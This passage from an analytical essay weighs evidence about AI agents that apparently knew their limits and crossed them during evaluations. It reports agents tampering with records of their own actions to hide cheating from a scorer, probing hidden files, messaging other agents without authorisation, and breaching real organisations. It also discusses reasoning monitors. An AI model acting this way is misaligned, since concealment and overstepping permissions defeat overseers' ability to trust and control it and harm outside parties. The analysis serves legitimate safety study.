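The main evidence that the agents understood the limits is their written reasoning, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its action. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The researchers also couldn't question the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the researchers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

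On the other hand, the agents' conduct agrees with what they wrote. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small ways. They did this because they expected the scorer to disqualify a flag obtained by cheating. They would have had no reason to hide their methods if they thought they had completed the test as intended.

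The misconduct also seems to have come from training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorized messages between agents increased in the same way. The critics of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect this, since the agents were told their task in plain language but learned the habit through reward.

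Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can still point out that the plans were readable. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The investigators had improved these tools using what they learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors would detect the next one.

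The monitors also give some support to Barnett. They read what an agent is doing and judge whether it is acceptable, which is close to the function he had in mind, and on this evidence their judgments are good enough to be useful. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger can reply that the attacking agents correctly made the same judgments about themselves and went ahead anyway. Both points seem right. The incident is strong evidence that a model can know a limit and cross it. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can train a model to respect one, since the same company's production setup reduced the behavior so much.

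In line with this diagnosis, OpenAI is training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from agents without authority, and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. In the host's case, such an agent would report that it couldn't produce a list that satisfied the script without removing John, then wait for an answer.

### Two cases with less detail

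Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. A misconfigured test may lead a model to believe that a real company's computers are part of the exercise. The model would then be following its instructions as well as it could, and the mistake would belong to the people who set up the test. If the model saw signs that the target was real and carried on, the case would be more like the one at OpenAI. Either could have happened in a misconfigured test.

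In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. That result alone doesn't show why. The model may have misjudged where its scope ended because the limits were unclear, or it may have known and continued, as many agents did in July. Clearer permissions would help in the first case. In the second, the developers would have to change the training or rely on software that blocks the action whatever the model decides.
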